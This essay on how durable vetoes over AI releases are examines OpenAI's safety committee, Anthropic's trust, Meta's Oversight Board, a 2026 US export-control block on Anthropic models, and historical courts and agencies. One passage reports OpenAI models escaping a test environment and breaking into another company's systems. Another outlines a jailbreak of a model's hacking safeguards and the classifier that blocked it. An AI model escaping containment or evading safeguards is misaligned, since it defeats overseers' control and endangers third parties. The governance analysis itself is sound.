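A few days after the agreements, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release. He told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." In May 2026, he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had held up a model on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

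Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee's veto is more than symbolic. OpenAI evidently waited after both requests, and the committee kept its powers. OpenAI benefited in the trial from showing that its nonprofit mattered, but Kolter was under oath, and two requests in about twenty months is a modest claim.

The evidence is thin, though. Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Two week-long delays to finish some tests, for example, would have been too minor for OpenAI to fight. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. Weingast and Moran faced the same difficulty with Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, but they had years of public cases to compare, while the committee's proceedings are confidential.

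Kolter's word "request" is also weaker than the wording of the agreements, which let the committee "require" safeguards. He may just have been polite, and a board committee that gets its way by asking has no reason to issue orders. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if managers refused a request.

### Nine directors on both boards

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, counts eleven directors on the nonprofit's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. These nine owe a duty only to the mission on safety matters, but they must also consider investors on most other matters, and they have to keep the two roles apart.

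They could also outvote Kolter on the nonprofit's board. The published terms don't appear to restrict that board's reasons for changing the committee's members. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before certain changes, such as a sale of control or a new mission, but replacing the committee's chair is not on the published list. If the committee blocked a very valuable model, the other directors could therefore appoint a chair more willing to release it, though the attorneys general might object afterward.

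The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training language models with human feedback. Christiano joined Kolter's committee. In a post about the appointment, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment may have been a public relations move. Even if it was, OpenAI put a public critic of its safety record on the committee that reviews its releases. But he is one member, and the committee would lose his independence if he left.

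The committee may also lack staff. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee consists of part-time directors, who presumably depend on OpenAI's employees for test results and explanations. The agreements require the company to supply the nonprofit with personnel and other resources, so the resources for overseeing the company come from the company itself.

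At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain sees this as a sign that OpenAI does not take the nonprofit's oversight role seriously. That may be too harsh, since the question was about research, and an overseer can work without its own laboratory as long as it has someone who can judge whether the company's tests are good.

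In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said afterward that its safety committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models, and whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the break-in. OpenAI had not publicly answered either question by September.

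The incident also exposed a gap in the committee's power. The published terms let it oversee how OpenAI develops models, but they explicitly let it stop only releases. One of the models involved had not been released, so a veto on releases would not have stopped the tests. Merrell exploited a similar gap with its thalidomide "trials". In August the attorneys general of fifteen other states wrote to OpenAI asking it to stop some of these tests (Iowa Attorney General et al., 2026). The committee may have asked for the same thing in private.

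OpenAI did show some restraint of its own by pausing part of its training and testing when a new model, Astra, approached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. But the framework was meant to specify the safeguards for such a model before one existed, and Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was still improvising them shortly before it released Astra in early September. The committee could have held the model back until OpenAI had updated the framework. It is not publicly known whether the members considered this.

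### The missing report and the share sale

The agreements also require OpenAI to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. OpenAI could use the report to disclose how often the committee has delayed a model, and for what kind of reason, without revealing trade secrets, and Kolter has already disclosed part of this information in open court.

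OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in 2027. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined the boards of both the company and the nonprofit in July. Both banks are OpenAI customers.

If OpenAI listed on the stock market, its share price would react to every decision the committee makes. In 2023 the employees happened to have one share sale pending. After a listing they could sell on most trading days, and they would see within minutes how much a delayed model had lowered the value of their shares. Sarepta's share price fell in this way after the pause of Elevidys.

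The nonprofit has a similar interest. It holds shares and a right to more of them if the company's value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could tilt the committee toward speed. The effect may be small because the committee's members don't get this money, but the organization they serve would be richer if they said yes.

The nonprofit must approve any new class of shares with votes on directors, which gives it some control over the terms of a listing. The committee's rights depend partly on an unpublished contract, and OpenAI has not confirmed that they would survive a listing.

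### Meta's Oversight Board

Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to work for humanity's benefit. Few of them have given outsiders any power to hold them to that claim. The longest-running company check of this kind comes from social media.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. Meta must comply with the Board's rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down, but the Board can only advise on policy. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reports more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

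In January 2025 Meta ended its use of outside fact-checkers in the US and loosened its rules on hateful speech. It had asked its Oversight Board for policy advice in the past, but did not do so before announcing these changes. In April the Board said Meta had acted hastily and had not shown that it had studied the effects on human rights. Meta kept the new policy, which the Board had no power to block.

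Meta had no need to attack the Board, because it could comply with every ruling and still change the rules for judging posts. A single post matters very little to Meta, so it has little reason to resist a ruling about one. Content policy affects its costs and its relations with governments, and Meta kept the final decision on it. A body can survive for years on these terms, but its survival is poor evidence that a company would obey a ruling that was expensive to follow.

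The Board has some protection that OpenAI's committee lacks, because it now recruits its own members and publishes its reasons. Meta still provides all of its money, through a trust. A founding member maintains in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that this has not compromised the Board's independence, but would like other companies to contribute.

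A committee that reviews AI releases makes fewer and larger decisions. An AI company could still copy Meta's method by letting outsiders rule on individual models while the company rewrites the safety standard they apply. OpenAI's committee has an advantage here because it can halt a release even if it meets the company's standard.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may consider the wider effects of releasing a system as well as the interests of shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders did not think this was enough. In 2023 they created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who had advised Anthropic, described the trust as a group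 of experts who would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. By July 2026 directors chosen by the Trust held a majority.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17 for a planned share listing, describes how control of the company is divided among several groups.

| Who | What their shares decide |
|---|---|
| The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
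| The seven founders, through one shared vote | 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Employees other than the founders | Vote only on certain limited matters |
| Public investors | Share the other 49.9 percent on general matters |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Generally no vote |

The Trust can't halt a release itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's filing denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Overruling him would put the directors in the position of OpenAI's board in 2023, opposed by a popular founder and employees who own shares.

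Anthropic's structure protects the Trust well against outside investors. The public can't outvote the founders, however many shares it buys. The founders' vote lapses if fewer than three of them remain in their shared company for 90 days, while the Trust's power has no end date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

When Anthropic set up the Trust, it said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the October version of the filing that the founders and employees together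 can now overrule the Trust (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

If that reading is right, the people most likely to resist a veto can also remove it. Anthropic's employees could get their way by voting, without having to threaten to leave as OpenAI's did. Such an override could be useful if the wrong people gained control of the trust, as happened with constitutional courts in Hungary and Poland. Anthropic's employees may also care more about safety than most investors, and the founders would need their agreement. But employees will own shares in a listed company, and a blocked model could cost them a lot of money. An override that took effect only after a long delay, with the trustees' objections made public, would be harder to use against a single unwelcome decision.

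The trustees have other weaknesses. They serve terms of only one year, which Yoshino and Lemos criticize along with the secrecy of the agreement that governs the Trust. The trustees choose their own successors, so the short terms make them vulnerable mainly to pressure from one another. In late October 2026, one of the five seats was empty, and the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks their backgrounds make the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Christiano, now on OpenAI's committee, was one of the Trust's first trustees and left in 2024.

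In February 2026 Anthropic dropped most of a pledge not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards. According to Just Security, its chief scientist said one-sided commitments no longer made sense while competitors raced ahead. The pledge was the closest thing Anthropic had to a safety veto over itself, and the company could rewrite it without going to court or changing its charter. The Trust has not publicly blocked a model. The US government issued the order that stopped two models in June 2026.

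## The US government's 2026 block on two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released three days earlier. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30.

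Most of the bodies described so far were weaker than the people they tried to stop. Anthropic, by contrast, could not dismiss Commerce officials, cut their budget or ignore them. The main danger of a government veto is that the government will use it to punish a company it dislikes or spare one it likes.

### A voluntary review, ten days old

Ten days before the block, President Trump had chosen a much milder approach, a voluntary review. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design it. Developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving other partners access. The National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of hacking ability.

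An earlier version had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In May, Trump canceled a signing event for that version. PBS quotes him as saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

Some officials had publicly talked of an "FDA for AI". The final text's section on new models does not authorize a mandatory license, and another clause preserves the departments' existing legal powers, so Commerce could still use older laws. Tech Policy Press reads the text as forbidding an "FDA for AI", but the wording is narrower than that.

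Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. In February, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026), an anonymous compilation. Lawfare calls the designation legally dubious.

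### From a phone call to a shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations to use in defending software. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available, with strong safeguards against hacking.

Researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way around some of these safeguards, and told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials during a call about something else. According to The Decoder, at least five other companies had contacted senior officials by the next morning.

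| Date (2026, Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12, early in the day | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, by their account |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials phone and give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the company's account |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order |
| June 12, by 10 p.m. | Both models are off |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
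| June 26 | Commerce lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official calls the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A person close to Anthropic says that nobody begged or even asked, and that the company got a deadline with no details of the threat. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the deadline was given in the 1 p.m. call, but according to other reports it came with the written order.

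Anthropic probably knew roughly what the complaint was. According to Digital Today, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on the calls that the bypass worked only in a narrow way, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making the wrong decision. But even by the government's account, Anthropic had only hours to answer a finding that officials had learned of the day before.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the laws behind the order but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Gizmodo reports that his letter did not mention hacking.

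Anthropic set out its objections the same evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

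It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

### How the models came back

By default, a product usually stays available unless the government orders its withdrawal. Once Lutnick had sent his letter, the default favored the government, because the models had to stay off until Commerce granted a license or changed its mind, and Commerce had no deadline for either.

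During the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before the government lifted the order.

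Anthropic also tested the Amazon findings on other models, and several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers did not think the original safeguards were weak, though they could still have thought this particular hole worth closing.

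Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction, according to people quoted by Fortune (2026). Personal relations should not affect a decision about whether a model is safe.

Anthropic eventually promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The June 2 order had said that it did not authorize approval.

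The government used a milder form of the same power on OpenAI. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and described the restriction as temporary.

Dean Ball, who had served in the Trump administration, argued that the voluntary program had become a licensing system that companies couldn't refuse. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get a license.

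### Doubts about the law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends to tell a single company that it needs an export license. These letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce had often sent them to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but it had never sent one this broad.

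Lawfare thinks export-control law gave the order at least a plausible basis. But lawyers and members of Congress raised several problems.

- The rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order covered every foreign person, so it also shut out a British nurse or a Canadian lawyer. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible.
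- People who use Fable 5 send it requests over the internet and never receive the model itself. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of software as something other than an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that a bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have it.
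- Lutnick also relied on a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether he had followed that law's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked who would decide when access could return, and by what criteria.

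Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. It dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. So no court ruled on whether Commerce has the power to issue such an order, and the department can try to issue another.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that AI companies make most of their money on a model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period is four months, an 18-day block uses up 15 percent of it, and a lawsuit could easily last longer than the whole period. A right to sue is therefore of little use to an AI developer unless a court can rule within days or weeks.

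### Security measure or revenge?

The government had a serious case for the block. Anthropic had said that the hacking skills of Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, so the public depended on Fable 5's safeguards for protection. A respected company had found a way past some of them. The NSA reviewed the findings, and officials judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today. They could not know within a day how far the problem went. Blocking the models produced a fix, and the government could and did reverse the block, whereas waiting might have allowed an attack that nobody could undo.

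Other observers suspected favoritism or revenge. Just Security notes that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and that some people linked the order to the Pentagon's action in February. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, denied any link, according to Fortune (2026). Ball, quoted by Steptoe, called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery."

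The public evidence fits a security scare better than planned revenge. Amazon, one of Anthropic's business partners, made the complaint, and the government restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later. But the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch, and OpenAI lost no existing customers, whereas Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. The government may have treated them differently only because OpenAI agreed and Anthropic had refused.

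The block was probably too broad even if officials acted in good faith. Weaker models that could do the same things stayed on sale, and the government never explained what made Fable 5 different. The order also shut down Mythos 5, though the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards and only selected partners could use Mythos 5. If the government had published its technical findings, outsiders could have checked whether they justified the order. A secret letter without reasons gives outsiders little way to tell whether officials acted out of fear or spite.

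### The September accord

On September 29 Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its text leaves open whether Congress should later turn these steps into law.

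Companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, objected that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Trump said the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force to oversee the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, who had argued with Amodei in June, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

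In early December the companies agreed to the first deadlines. By December 31 each must form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

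| Measure | Is it legally binding? |
|---|---|
| June 2 executive order | On federal agencies. Developers take part voluntarily |
| June 12 export-control letter | Yes, on Anthropic, until Commerce withdrew it on June 30 |
| Anthropic's promises to the government | Apparently not, though Commerce could try to impose controls again |
| September accord and its deadlines | No |

None of the published pledges lets an auditor or the task force stop a release. The request is voluntary, but the companies have a reason to cooperate. They have seen the same administration shut off a competitor's model in an afternoon, and refusing could hurt their own business.

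### Testing a veto held by the stronger side

This veto meets most of the earlier definition of a durable veto. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and the government kept the power it had claimed. But the government never published conditions for using that power, so nobody can say whether they were met. A veto like this could last for decades without making AI safer, so it needs three tests besides durability.

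One question is whether the power is tied to safety. Export-control law concerns foreigners' access to technology. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans, including American criminals, without fixing the vulnerability. Developers may now build such checks, and a second order would then stop much less. Export controls are also poorly suited to dangers that don't depend on who the user is, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. However, because the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, it also restricted some internal use, which most vetoes on release do not.

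The power to block a model should also be reviewable. Anthropic received no written account of the evidence and no hearing, and the only lawsuit ended without a ruling. In the same month, Lisa Cook kept her seat at the Federal Reserve because Trump had skipped similar steps. An emergency order can reasonably come before a hearing, but the hearing should follow within days.

The power would be hardest for the government to use against a company it favors. Musk sat next to Trump at the lunch for the September accord. Nobody knows whether Lutnick would have sent the same letter if Amazon had found the same vulnerability in a model from Musk's company, xAI.

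If the government blocked models selectively, many dangerous ones would still be released. Suppose, with invented figures, that favored companies make half of all dangerous models, and the government blocks 10 percent of theirs and 90 percent of the rest. It would stop only half of the dangerous models. Companies would also learn that good relations with the president protect a model from being blocked better than good safeguards do.

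A company that fears such a veto might also give way in disputes unrelated to the model's safety. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance. A developer would find it harder to refuse such a demand if officials could take its best model off the market the same week. This resembles anticipatory restraint, except that the company holds back because it fears the checking body.

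Several bills in Congress would establish a statutory power to block models, which could add the conditions and hearings that are now missing. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the heads of any agency that held this power, and so could still press them to be lenient with an ally.

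## What separates the bodies that lasted from those that fell

The table compares fourteen of the clashes described so far. It leaves out OpenAI's safety committee, because OpenAI has not publicly fought it, and the Commerce Department, because it was stronger than the company it stopped.

| Body and what it said no to | If the body does nothing | Who appoints and removes | Who pays | Who must act on the decision | Retaliation | Outcome |
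|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court, 1803: a clause enlarging its own powers | Law stands | President and Senate appoint; two-thirds of the Senate removes | Congress | Nobody | One justice impeached | Gave way on the abolished judgeships, kept its power |
| US Supreme Court, 1935–37: New Deal laws | Laws stand | Same | Congress | Executive, lower courts | Court-packing plan, defeated | Gave way on economic laws, kept other powers |
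| Hungary's Constitutional Court, 2010: a tax | Tax applies | Two-thirds of parliament | Parliament | Government, which complied | Jurisdiction stripping, court packing | Disabled, partly repaired in 2026 |
| Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, 2016: a law obstructing it | Law applies | Lower house elects, president swears in | Parliament | Prime minister's office | Rulings unpublished, disputed judges seated | Captured, still in dispute |
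| Kenya's Supreme Court, 2017: a president's re-election | President stays | Commission selects, president appoints | Parliament | Electoral commission | Threats, budget cuts, blocked appointments | Survived |
| Southern African tribunal, 2008: farm seizures | Seizures continue | Member states' leaders | Member states | Zimbabwe | Judges' terms left to lapse | Fell |
| WTO Appellate Body: trade measures | Appeals stay pending | All members, by consensus | Member states | Losing government | Blocked appointments | Fell |
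| International Criminal Court, 2024: immunity for Israel's prime minister | No prosecution | Member states, by two-thirds | Member states | Member states | Sanctions | Working, under threat |
| Product-safety commission, 2025: unsafe batteries | Sales continue | President, with the Senate | Congress | Manufacturers | Three members dismissed, for disputed reasons | Working, under the president's control |
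| Federal Reserve, 2025: the president's demand for lower interest rates | Rates stay put | President, with the Senate; removal for cause | Its own income | Nobody outside | Attempted dismissal | Survived |
| FDA, 1960–62: thalidomide | Sales begin after 60 days | Agency managers | Congress | Nobody; Merrell had to wait | Complaints to superiors | Succeeded |
| FDA, 2025: Elevidys | Shipments continue | Political appointees | Congress | Sarepta | Official forced out for two weeks | Partly backed down |
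| Health-research agency, 1994: back surgery | Surgery continues | Health department | Congress | Doctors, insurers | Budget cut | Stopped issuing guidelines |
| OpenAI's board, 2023: Altman's leadership | Altman stays | The board itself | The company | Employees | Threat of mass resignation | Three of four directors lost their seats |

### Testing each feature

Whether a body lasted correlates most closely with who controlled its membership. In Hungary, Southern Africa and the WTO, opponents could fill the seats or keep them empty on their own, and they disabled all three bodies. Kenyatta could hold up appointments to the lower courts but could not dismiss the Supreme Court's judges, who later ruled against him again.

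In three cases, the outcome didn't match the formal protections. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors and still lost. Frances Kelsey had no special protection but prevailed with her superiors' backing. Roosevelt's party could have enlarged the Supreme Court by ordinary law, but many of its senators refused.

It also helps if no opponent has to act before a decision takes effect. The Federal Reserve sets its interest rates itself, and a separate commission ran Kenya's new election. Poland's tribunal needed the prime minister's office to publish its rulings, and the Southern African tribunal needed Zimbabwe to obey. Hungary is the exception, because the government complied with the tax ruling and then changed the constitution. So not needing an opponent to act seems to protect single decisions better than it protects the body that makes them.

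Funding mattered less than one might expect. Budget cuts made the health-research agency stop writing guidelines, but they did not stop Kenya's judges. The president dismissed the product-safety commission's members without cutting its budget. The International Criminal Court has fairly secure funding, but sanctions can keep it from using a bank.

The table provides almost no evidence about how much the default rule matters, because in nearly every row the activity goes ahead unless the body acts. The rule's importance is easier to see in Kenya, where judges failed to assemble in October 2017 and the election they might have postponed took place the next day.

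### Written protections for judges

Constitutions protect judges through measures such as long terms, guaranteed salaries and special procedures for selecting and removing them. Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, compared such protections with judges' independence in practice. Only the rules on selection and removal made a difference, and they worked in combination. Kenya's constitution has both kinds. Hungary's judges had fixed terms, but that helped little once the governing party could add new judges by itself.

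Melton and Ginsburg found the strongest effect in authoritarian regimes and in countries where something else checks the executive. A rule against dismissal probably needs someone outside the government to enforce it. The product-safety commissioners had a strict one, but the Supreme Court would not enforce it while their case continued.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence* reviews research on the link between judges' independence in law and in practice, and the results range from weakly positive to weakly negative. Countries may write stronger protections because their governments have interfered with judges before, so a negative link need not mean that the protections do harm.

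### Threats against the US Supreme Court

Gerald Rosenberg's 1992 study and several others examined particular periods when Congress was hostile to the Supreme Court. According to Clark, these studies generally found that the Court deferred more to Congress afterward. They suggested that the justices feared losing some of their powers.

Clark's year-by-year count, described earlier, supports the same conclusion, though Clark thinks the justices worry more about their public standing than about losing powers. In Clark's interviews with three justices and ten former law clerks, one justice said that House members "really have their finger on the pulse of the public."

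If Clark is right, the bills should matter less to a popular Court, and the data fit this. When the Court was popular, the bills had no detectable effect on how many laws it struck down, and the effect grew as its popularity fell. This evidence is suggestive at best, because direct polling covers only 32 of the years and the estimated difference in effect between a popular and an unpopular Court could be due to chance.

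Counting bills also gives an empty gesture the same weight as a serious threat. Researchers are now trying to improve on this for state courts. Leonard's *New Data on Court Curbing by State Legislatures* collects more than 1,200 bills to restrict them, and Catalano (2025) tests whether more detailed measures, such as the level of court a bill targets, work better than a simple count.

### How often agencies die

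*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 251 of 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, or 59 percent, had ended by the close of 1997, although political scientists used to say that government agencies live forever. Their work usually moved to another agency. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new board took over its remaining duties.

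Politics was a major reason agencies ended. An agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk more than tripled if one party controlled both the White House and Congress when the agency was created and the other party later controlled both. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order or similar action.

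Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, used nearly the same data to study which features of agencies are associated with long survival. The figures below are a statistical model's estimates of an agency's chance of surviving fifty years.

| Feature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from the White House's normal budget review | About 60% | 20% |
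| Regulates an industry or activity | 48% | 25% |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 35% | 25% |

Rules that reserve seats for both parties more than doubled an agency's chance of surviving. But agencies run by a commission were less likely to survive than those with a single head unless they also had protections such as fixed terms and party balance, so creating a commission is not much of a safeguard by itself.

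Only 39 agencies had the exemption behind the seemingly impressive budget result, and they included courts' offices, government corporations and bodies that work for Congress. Most of them still depended on Congress for money, so we can infer little from it about an agency with its own income. The result for fixed terms is also statistically weak.

A larger problem is that Lewis measured only whether an organization continued to exist, not whether it stayed independent. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which has fixed terms and is on the list of budget-exempt agencies, counts as a success by this measure even though the president now controls it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technology, was on the same list, but Congress abolished it in 1995.

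*Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares that office with three other agencies that Congress tried to eliminate. The two that regulated airlines and surface transport also ended, while the National Endowment for the Arts survived. The paper attributes the endowment's survival to its active network of allies. That explanation is hard to test with only one survivor, but it fits the surgeons' success against the health-research agency, which had fewer supporters in Congress than they did.

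### Pressure on central banks

Central banks can be compared across many countries because most have similar jobs. In *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, the economist Carola Binder used regular country reports from two research firms to record when politicians pressed 118 central banks to change their policies. Between 2010 and 2019, about 39 percent of the banks faced such pressure at least once, nearly always to make borrowing easier.

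A central bank's legal independence was almost unrelated to how often it came under pressure. Turkey's central bank ranked around the top tenth for legal independence but faced pressure in 60 percent of the quarters studied. Pressure was less common in countries with strong checks and balances. Having a nationalist president or ruling party was the factor most closely associated with pressure.

Legal protection may still be useful. Binder's main measure records attacks, not whether they worked, and a government that already controls its central bank has no need to pressure it. But inflation tended to rise after a bank came under pressure, even when the bank reportedly resisted. Binder suggests that people start to expect the bank to give in. An attack on an AI safety agency could similarly do damage even if it failed, for instance if developers began to plan on the agency backing down next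 time.

Politicians seldom changed the law in Binder's data, where about 1.5 percent of central banks a year lost some legal independence between 2010 and 2012. SUERF's *Populism and Central Bank Independence* finds that a rise in populism within a country tends to be followed by weaker legal independence, but not by the dismissal of governors. In the US in 2025, by contrast, the president tried to remove a governor without changing the law.

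### Three explanations

One explanation is that a body lasts if its legal design protects its members' terms and its money. This is a good explanation for Kenya and the two international courts that fell, but a poor one for OpenAI's board, which had almost complete legal security, and for the product-safety commission, whose legal protection was stricter than the Federal Reserve's.

The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg, who also co-wrote the study of judges' protections, offers a different answer in his insurance theory. Politicians who expect to lose power will accept an independent court now because it will protect them in opposition. Suppose a party gains 3 from controlling a court while it governs and loses 10 from facing a court controlled by its rivals. It then expects to benefit from attacking the court only if it thinks its chance of losing the next election is below 30 percent.

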